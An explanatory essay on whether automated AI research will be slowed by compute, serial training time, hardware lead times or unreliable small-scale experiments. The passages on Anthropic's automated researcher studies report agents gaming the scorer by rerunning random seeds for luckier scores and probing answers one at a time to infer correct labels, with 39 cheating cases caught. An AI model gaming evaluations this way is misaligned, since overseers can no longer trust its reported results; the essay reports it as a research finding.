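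Mass production then limited how many guns could use the fuze. Tuve recalled that five companies had made tubes that worked, but one never got beyond laboratory production and another never made more than 4,000 a day. A third company reached 260,000 a day. Fuze production rose from about 500 a day in the first month to more than 40,000 a day by the end of 1944, and Howeth says the price fell from $732 to $18 per fuze. Allied commanders also restricted the fuze's use over land until December 1944, to keep the enemy from recovering an unexploded shell.

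### Autoresearch

Some AI experiments are quicker than the fuze tests. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, let an AI agent work for two days on the code that trains a small language model. The agent, part of a system he called autoresearch, changed the code, trained the model for a short fixed time, checked the result and decided what to try next. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that made training faster. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster.

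Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried it on a model trained with his company's data. He reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments in one night.

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for better model designs and settings, mostly by trying random or evolutionary variations. Karpathy replied that his agent was much more powerful because it could write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet.

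His code was only 630 lines, and he acknowledged that the work would be much more complex in a large company. He expected companies to have many agents improve small models together, then try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. According to Kahn, he thought the method would suit any goal that can be measured efficiently, either directly or through a stand-in such as training a smaller model.

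### Research by teams of agents

Anthropic tested a more open-ended version on a problem in AI safety. If AI systems become smarter than people, people will have to train them without always knowing the right answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small-scale analogue of this problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one that makes mistakes. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

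Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their results and code, and reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours. The agents and computing cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent-hour. Each training run took less than two hours because the models were small.

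The comparison favored the agents, which started with the code for the researchers' methods and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company disqualified the cheating it detected. The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which the agents had used to develop it, so the result was not just luck.

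When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it made no significant difference. They tested only that method and used a simple way of scoring, so the failure may not be typical.

The agents did much better when the researchers gave each one a different starting point, however vague. Without different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas, but they still scored almost three times as high as the two people. Adding more agents therefore helps less if they all try the same things. Anthropic suggested that many cheap experiments might partly make up for weak research judgement.

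A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Each team had five agents and up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and then shared the result with the other agents.

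The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour. They also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who covered seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on each of those seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

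The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, and Chen and colleagues did not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' best score for each problem was the highest of about 150, so it was probably due in part to luck. Still, people could not have tried 150 methods in two days, which the agents could do partly because the runs were so small.

The agents produced 1,601 methods. At one half-hour run each, the training took about 800 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of what Owen and Bye gave each of their agents. A company with 100,000 chips could run all 1,601 at once on less than 2% of them and finish in half an hour, but then no method could build on the results of another. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score on flattery instead of 23%. Chen and colleagues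 ran each version of the experiment only once, so the difference might be due to chance.

In another experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours improving a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show that this method could replace the company's full training. But some experiments on large models need little compute, because the researcher starts from an already trained model.

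### Slow corporations

These studies show what agents can do with a few chips, but not how much faster a whole company would progress. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) tried to answer that question with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagined three companies with very different staffs but the same total chip time, equivalent to running one H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) for about 10 million years.

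| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of a leading AI company | A leading AI company that has hired quickly | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 10 million chips for one calendar year and AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people. To them, the year would seem to last 50 years and the chips would seem 50 times slower, so the table lists the company as having 50 years and a fiftieth of the chips.

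Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expected AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, with a best guess of about twenty times. They asked for an explanation from anyone who thought that SlowCorp would achieve very little but that AutomatedCorp would not be much faster than NormalCorp.

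The thought experiment is a good argument against the strictest form of the compute view. Whitfill and colleagues' model has no term for researchers, so it implies that all three companies would make the same progress. It is hard to believe that 800 ordinary researchers with one week would achieve as much as 4,000 with a year, even with enough chips.

A milder version of the compute view, that research needs both people and chips, could still be right. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves compared this to growing wheat with land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much would hardly grow more. If AI companies today have about the right number of researchers for their chips, they could lose a lot by becoming SlowCorp and gain little by becoming AutomatedCorp.

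Greenblatt and Lifland doubted that companies are so close to that balance. A company can hire more people, but it can't hire researchers who think 50 times as fast at any salary. They also pointed out that research compute had grown more than 10-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and that both people and chips had continued to matter throughout.

A reader commented below the essay that the largest training runs had grown too, so researchers could not run many more near-frontier experiments than before. If near-frontier experiments are the ones that matter, the growth in compute doesn't show what happens when experiments become plentiful. One of the essay's two co-authors suggested in response that a company could aim for a final model a thousand times smaller and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would give up a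 little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research then went much faster.

Greenblatt and Lifland had another argument for expecting a large speed-up. Suppose aliens think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as many chips. They might conclude from their own companies that faster researchers would hardly help, even though human companies would be far ahead of theirs. People who expect faster researchers to hardly help AutomatedCorp could be making the same mistake. Without evidence that extra thinking stops being useful at about human speed, it would be a strange coincidence if it did.

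This is a good reason to expect some speed-up, but its size is still a guess. SlowCorp may seem weak partly because today's methods, such as training runs that last for months, would not fit into a week. Greenblatt and Lifland asked readers to ignore such practical problems, but it's hard to judge how a company would perform without them. If SlowCorp had always been short of time, it would have developed different methods, and the gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp might be much smaller than tenfold.

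### Cheap runs can still be scarce

A company can run short of compute even when each experiment is cheap. With 100,000 chips, it could run 4.8 million half-hour experiments a day on one chip each, but only about 100 experiments a year at a tenth the size of GPT-4.5's training run. When experiments get cheaper, researchers usually try more ideas, repeat their tests or move to larger models. The chips are soon fully used again, and each experiment takes the place of something else the company could have run on them.

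This is the main objection to the view that cheap experiments will keep compute from setting the pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a related point, although the company expects AI to keep accelerating research. It notes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, and that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results.

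AutomatedCorp would have the same problem. Measured in the time they experience, its researchers would have one chip each, compared with 2,500 for each researcher at NormalCorp. They could run many experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, but would have to share chips for anything larger.

Supporters of this view reply that better researchers choose better experiments, and so learn more from the same number of chips. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments to find 20 improvements. If it had skipped half of the failed experiments and still found all 20, it would have needed 360 runs. With perfect foresight it would have needed only 20, but no researcher could manage that, partly because failed experiments often suggest what to try next.

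Chen and colleagues proposed training AI systems to predict which methods will work, so that researchers can save compute-heavy runs for the most promising ones. In the earlier study, Wen and colleagues found that agents did better when they could plan their own work than when they had to follow fixed steps. Agents that planned their own work would test the assumption behind an idea with a quick, small experiment before starting a full training run.

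Agents also waste experiments. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents, like those in Owen and Bye's test, reran the same method to try for a luckier score. The researchers caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of them were reruns of this kind.

There is some evidence that AI systems are getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These figures show improvement over five months, but they don't show that Claude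 has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

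## The view that the slowest steps are ones more chips cannot shorten

On the third view of automated AI research, the slowest step is a wait that a company would face even with excellent researchers and plenty of chips for experiments. A large training run takes weeks or months, a power plant takes years to build, and a test that depends on how customers behave over three months takes three months. These waits determine how long a single step takes, whereas a shortage of experiment compute mostly limits how many experiments a company can run in a given time.

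### Why one run cannot use ever more chips

A model learns from its training text in batches. The chips process one batch and adjust the model's numbers before starting the next. For each batch, the data also has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, concluded that these two sequences, from batch to batch and from layer to layer, are the main obstacles to training much larger models in a fixed time.

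One way to use more chips is to make each batch larger, so that the run needs fewer steps. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best adjustment, but beyond a certain point the extra accuracy hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a formula from earlier research for the progress made in one step:

progress = M / (1 + k/b)

Here *b* is the batch size, *M* is the most one step could achieve with an unlimited batch, and *k* is the critical batch size, beyond which the gains fall off quickly. When *b* equals *k*, a step achieves half of *M*. A batch ten times as large achieves about 91% of *M*, so ten times as many chips would finish the run only about 1.8 times as fast, and no number of chips could more than double its speed.

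The other way is to divide the work of each layer among more chips. The chips must then exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes a few microseconds however little data it carries. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* worked out the shortest time these exchanges allow for a run:

T = (20N / B) × 4 × n × d

By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens of training text for each of its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. A model with *N* parameters therefore needs about 20*N*/*B* training steps, where *B* is the batch size in tokens. Each step needs four exchanges in each of the *n* layers, and each exchange takes a time *d*. With 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.

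At 4 million tokens per batch, the largest model that could finish training in three months would have about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2×10³¹ floating-point operations (FLOP), a limit Epoch AI called the "latency wall". At about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, a thousandth of that limit, chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data. The largest known run in 2024 used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2×10²⁸ in around three years.

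These limits are far above today's models. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same formula gives a minimum of only six hours. A company would need millions of chips to come close to that, and the formula leaves out everything except the exchanges. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) used a fuller simulation of a smaller model, with 70 billion parameters. Each step took 2.1 seconds. Dividing the model among eight times as many chips made the steps 3.75 times as fast, and dividing it further did not help. At that speed, the five million steps of the trillion-parameter run would take about a month. So when a run lasts several months, part of the wait is still due to a shortage of chips.

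The number of steps could rise if companies run out of new text and have to train on the same text repeatedly. Min found that smaller batches then give better results, which means more steps. In an extreme example, training the 70-billion-parameter model on the same 10 trillion tokens about 214 times would need only 6,144 H100 chips but take 22.6 years. Min offered the figure as an illustration, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

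Other research has reduced the number of steps. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size is close to zero when training begins, then rises quickly and levels off. It therefore trained a small model with batches that started small and grew during training. The model ended up slightly better than the original after 43% fewer steps. Epoch AI estimated that chips would remain efficient for training runs of up to about 3×10³⁰ FLOP if batches could grow as fast with model size as one recent study suggested.

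Larger batches do less to shorten the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. In ordinary training the text already exists, so the model can process it all at once in 96 serial steps. To write a text of that length, the model has to produce one token at a time, which takes more than three million serial steps. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens would take almost three hours, and 500 rounds of such attempts would take about 58 days. Extra chips would allow more attempts in each round but would not make the rounds much shorter.

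### How long companies let runs last

Companies also choose how long to train. A run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run may produce a worse model than a shorter one that ends on the same day. In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues concluded that runs would probably last less than 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI updated the analysis in 2025 and put the limit at about nine months.

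The limit on the length of a training run follows from a trade-off. Suppose a company has a fixed date by which its model must be ready, and cannot change its chips or algorithms once a run has begun. Each extra month of training adds computing time, but also means starting a month earlier with worse technology. If the technology improves at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for the run is 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, a combined improvement of about 4.05-fold. *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or about 8.6 months.

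Since 2020, the training time of the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend it would reach the limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval ran from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stopped getting longer, companies would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

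Nine months is the longest training run that makes economic sense, but shorter runs are possible. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the same calculation would give about one month.

### Ten runs in a row

Suppose a company needs to run ten near-frontier experiments, each lasting three weeks, and must see each result before designing the next experiment. The series takes thirty weeks. With ten times as many chips, the company could run ten versions of each experiment at once and get a hundred results, but the series would still take thirty weeks unless the extra results let the company skip a round.

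Faster researchers would shorten only the time between runs. If people needed a week to interpret each result and plan the next experiment, the series would take forty weeks. Researchers who could do this instantly would cut it to thirty, a speed-up of 1.33.

Eth and Davidson replied that the runs could become shorter than three weeks. When researchers find a more efficient way to train, a company can use the gain to build a better model or to finish sooner. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could make runs a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for larger models. Ten one-week runs would take ten weeks instead of thirty. If the first run took three weeks and each later run took 80% as long as the one before, all ten would take about thirteen weeks, and even an endless series would take no more than fifteen.

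They also expected researchers to replace some large experiments with smaller ones, which finish sooner. Other improvements, such as better instructions for a model or better tools for it to use, don't require training a new model from scratch.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. Its central guess was that software must double in efficiency about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well uses up one more doubling, which brings the total to six. The effect is much larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

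That estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled what would happen if research became fully automated while a run still took 100 days. In one version, the explosion took 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it, or 10 months if the first run took 30 days. The modelled explosion ended when the equations gave infinite capability, which is impossible in reality, so the ratios between these times mean more than the times themselves.

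Forethought's reply works only if companies can spread training over enough chips. Forethought acknowledged that retraining could otherwise cause a much longer delay. For models of today's size, there seems to be plenty of room to spread training out, since a month is well below Epoch AI's nine-month limit. But if Min is right that training on repeated text favours small batches, there could be less room.

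### Waiting for chips and electricity

More experiment compute would help with many of these problems, but companies can't add it immediately. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long different kinds of expansion take.

| What a company needs | Investment in computing | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
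| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Major upgrades to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute added about a year to the wait. OpenAI's compute stock had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay this until about 2035, partly because investors would want to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next.

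Electrical equipment was also scarce in 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* reported in June that high-power transformers took three to five years to arrive and that manufacturers of switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, had orders booked into 2028. New sites had to wait three to seven years for a grid connection. The article also cited an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the large data centres due to open in 2026 would open late or not at all.

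Determined companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Supply can also grow quickly despite long waits if companies order early enough, as the rapid growth in AI chip sales since 2024 shows.

Long waits for chips mainly prevent companies from responding to a surprise. If AI researchers suddenly became much more capable, companies would already have ordered most of the chips available to those researchers over the following year. The Manhattan Project's leaders had a similar problem, because the plants they committed to in December 1942 largely determined how much uranium and plutonium they had in 1945.

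### Feedback from the outside world

Some tests of AI systems depend on events outside the data centre. An AI system might plan a company's sales campaign in minutes, but customers would take weeks or months to respond. Like the organisers of a vaccine trial, the company could collect more results by running more tests at once. But if each campaign lasts three months and the system has to learn from one before starting the next, it gets only four rounds a year.

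This is less of a problem in AI research than in many other jobs, because a system that tries to improve a training method can see the result as soon as the run ends. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) pointed out that AI companies can also study their own research directly, find where the AI systems go wrong and create training data to correct it. According to the note, data shortages are expected to slow an intelligence explosion, but probably not to more than double the time it takes.

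Forethought expected AI researchers to automate other jobs by developing methods that learn from as few examples as people do. Companies could then gather the necessary data quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore video cameras for four months, companies would have more than 300 years of recorded work per occupation.

Those recordings would contain many tasks that take an hour or a week, but none could show how a decision turned out a year later. Existing business records could fill part of the gap if their owners agreed to share them. Forethought was unsure that they would, since many companies believe their data protects them from competitors. But it thought AI companies could persuade them by paying enough or offering exclusive arrangements.

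### Integration and judgement

Even a project that needs no scarce material and no outside feedback can run late. In the 1960s IBM developed OS/360, the operating system for its System/360 family of computers. Frederick Brooks, who managed the work, estimated in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that it took about 5,000 person-years. The system was late, cost several times its original estimate and did not work very well until several releases after the first.

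Programmers can copy finished software almost for free, so production could not have caused the delay. Brooks put much of the blame on managers who treated people and months as interchangeable. He concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because new programmers have to learn about the project from people who are already busy, and everyone has to coordinate with more colleagues. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to coordinate, and a team of 100 has 4,950.

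Fred Brooks's rule for scheduling software projects gave a third of the time to planning, a sixth to writing code, a quarter to testing the parts and a quarter to testing the whole system. He found that few managers planned to spend half their time on testing, but most projects ended up doing so. If AI wrote the code instantly and nothing else changed, a project that followed the rule would finish only 1.2 times as fast.

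However, AI agents can run tests and correct faults as well as write code, and a company can copy an agent that already knows the project instead of training a new one. But some faults appear only when all the parts run together, and correcting one can reveal another. Similarly, two changes to the training of a new AI model may help separately but interfere with each other, and a company may not find out until it combines them in a large run.

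People also still choose which research to pursue, so projects may have to wait for their decisions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could make such choices by showing each model 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test included only preferences they felt strongly about. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher.

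With 92 pairs, luck could shift a model's score by about ten percentage points either way. The test also measured agreement with researchers' opinions, which may be wrong about what would work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness when experts made blind comparisons between AI-written proposals and papers that people published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. The AI proposals whose ideas were not found in any human paper did worst.

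AI models do better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight research problems to AI models and to 24 human experts, with at least two experts for each problem. Both groups could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments one at a time on a single chip. *TasteVal* compared how much chip time each model needed to match the best expert. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much.

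Since the experiments ran one after another, the gain saved time. If it also applied to the ten three-week runs, the company might need only four or five of them and finish in about 13 weeks. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. A company choosing between two research programmes may not learn for months whether it chose well.

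## Whether small experiments show what works in large models

Karpathy's agent ran its 700 experiments on a small language model, and the automated researchers at Anthropic mostly worked on small models too. Companies can afford to run enormous numbers of these experiments. But they make their money from large models, so they need to know whether a change that helps a small model will also help a large one.

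If small experiments usually show what works in large models, AI research resembles the development of the proximity fuze, where engineers learned most of what they needed from tests that took two days. If they often don't, a company has to try its ideas at close to full size, which is more like testing missiles by flying them. Much of the disagreement about compute is about how reliably small results carry over to large models.

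### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers try not to judge a method by a single small run. They train a "ladder" of models, each several times larger than the last, and see how the results change with size. For each model they record the loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text in documents it has not seen. They then fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results:

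L(C) = a + b·C^(−k)

*L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. Even with unlimited compute, a loss of *a* would remain, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The size of the rest depends on *b*, and it shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by *k*. If *k* is 0.1, ten times as much compute reduces this part by about 21%.

To compare two methods, researchers train a ladder of small models with each, fit a curve to each set of results and extend both curves to the size of the model they plan to train. In a made-up example, method A follows L = 2 + 2·C^(−0.10) and method B follows L = 2 + 2.3·C^(−0.12), where L is loss and C is compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run.

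| Compute | Loss with method A | Loss with method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.30 | A |
| 10 | 3.59 | 3.74 | A |
| 100 | 3.26 | 3.32 | A |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 2.80 | 2.76 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 2.50 | 2.44 | B |

Suppose the company can run ladders only up to 100 units. Method A does better in every run, so a researcher with only these results would drop method B. But at a million units, method A would need 3.9 times as much compute to match method B. Researchers call this factor the compute-equivalent gain. In the smallest run it is about 0.25, because method A could match method B with a quarter of the compute.

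Method A's lead shrinks at every step, so a researcher who fitted both curves would see that they were going to cross. The two ladders of small runs would use 222 units of compute, while testing both methods at full size would use two million.

Small errors grow when researchers extend a curve so far. Suppose chance raised method B's loss by 0.04 in the 100-unit run. A curve drawn through its 1-unit and 100-unit results would then cross method A's at about 30,000 units instead of 1,000. An error of 0.13 would make method A look better at every size.

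### Gains that grow with size

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They trained three kinds of model from scratch: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without several improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

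Most of the improvements were small and seemed to help about equally at every size, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers helped more when the target loss was lower. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

The other improvement that mattered more at larger sizes corrected a mistake about how to scale models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to a range of models and concluded that most extra compute should go into making models larger. By their rule, a company with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each in this example. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of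 Kaplan's models. The two rules give similar results within the range Kaplan's group tested but diverge beyond it, so in this case experiments on small models led to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to about 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They projected a total gain of 3,360-fold, including a factor of 1,309 from the two size-dependent improvements. Because such gains multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where those two improvements made up 88% of the total. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold, or 37% of the 2023 figure on the same scale, so nearly two-thirds of the progress appeared only in larger runs.

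These projections are shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that if the difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In either case, the two size-dependent improvements accounted for most of the gain. Researchers have also spent far more effort on training transformers well than on training LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

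The study may have understated the effect of size. It counted a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two higher estimates, 7-fold and 20-fold, from studies in which the gain kept growing with compute.

On the other hand, researchers have made a lot of progress at a modest fixed size. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

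A method's advantage can grow with size even when the same method is better at every size tested. The transformer beat the LSTM throughout the range that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, so researchers who compared the two at one small size would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its importance. If the fitted curves continued unchanged below that range, they would cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM would look better only in runs smaller than that. The experiments also showed that researchers can detect a difference in slope with small models if they test several sizes.

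Methods that perform poorly in small runs but well in large ones would do more harm, because researchers would have little reason to try them at scale. Gundlach and colleagues thought such methods could exist, but nobody knows how many of them researchers have discarded. It is easier to notice when a method works only in small runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

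More compute can also make up for weaker research judgement. Forethought pointed out that at today's scale even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. In a small run, careful tuning of the LSTM could hide the difference. A company that can do large runs would therefore notice such an improvement more easily than a company limited to small ones, even if the first company's researchers were less skilled.

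### What past ideas cost to find

If researchers could find new methods only in large runs, past discoveries should have used a lot of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 methods used in the main training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

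About half the methods would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half if they had been limited to eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine, which one H100 at full speed could perform in about 11 hours.

A quarter of the methods needed almost no computing. Most of these carry out the same calculations faster or divide them among more chips, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. The tests may still need a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for dividing a model among chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

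Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his figures include only the compute used to introduce each idea, and leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests in larger models. He also counted only methods that ended up in large models, so his list can't be used to estimate how often methods do well in small runs and then fail in large ones.

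His findings are therefore compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but most of its benefit came from much larger runs in later years. Introducing new ideas is also taking more compute. Among methods that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which is 10 to 100 times less than the largest models of 2025 used.

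### Settings and data

Some training settings seem to carry over well from one model size to another. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model's numbers, is one of the most important. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, using only 5% of the usual amount of text. They then fitted a curve to set the rate for every model in the main experiment. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used a similar method and confirmed at one training budget that the predicted rates were at or near the best. Both studies used small models, so they don't show how far up in size the predictions hold.

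Choices about data may carry over less reliably to large models. Patel and Han combined methods for building and training models from each year between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from those years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

They warned that the gain from data might shrink in larger models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it does best with carefully chosen text. A large model can use much more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the model must train on the same documents many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps when compute is limited but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

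The Pile and OpenWebText, two collections of training text, might swap ranks as training runs get larger. In Patel and Han's tests, the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, an older collection with only about nine billion tokens. They expected the Pile to do better in larger runs because it contains much more text, but they did not test this. Their test questions may also have favoured OpenWebText's ordinary web pages over the Pile's patents, computer code and research papers.

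### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how its results improve with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed, *R₀* is its starting value and *A* is the highest value it can reach. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

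They found that larger batches and longer answers both slowed early progress but led to higher success rates in the end. Some other choices made training unstable, but only after about 4,000 GPU-hours, much as a fault in the Thor missile's pump appeared only at high altitude. For stable methods, though, the early part of a run predicted the rest well. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

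Extrapolating from the first half of a training run saves less compute than predicting a large model from a small one, because researchers still have to run that half. A change can also matter more in a larger model. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model that already had other improvements. It clearly helped a much larger mixture-of-experts model, so researchers who had tested only the smaller one might have dropped it.

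Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, made similar forecasts for a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but less well for coding and planning.

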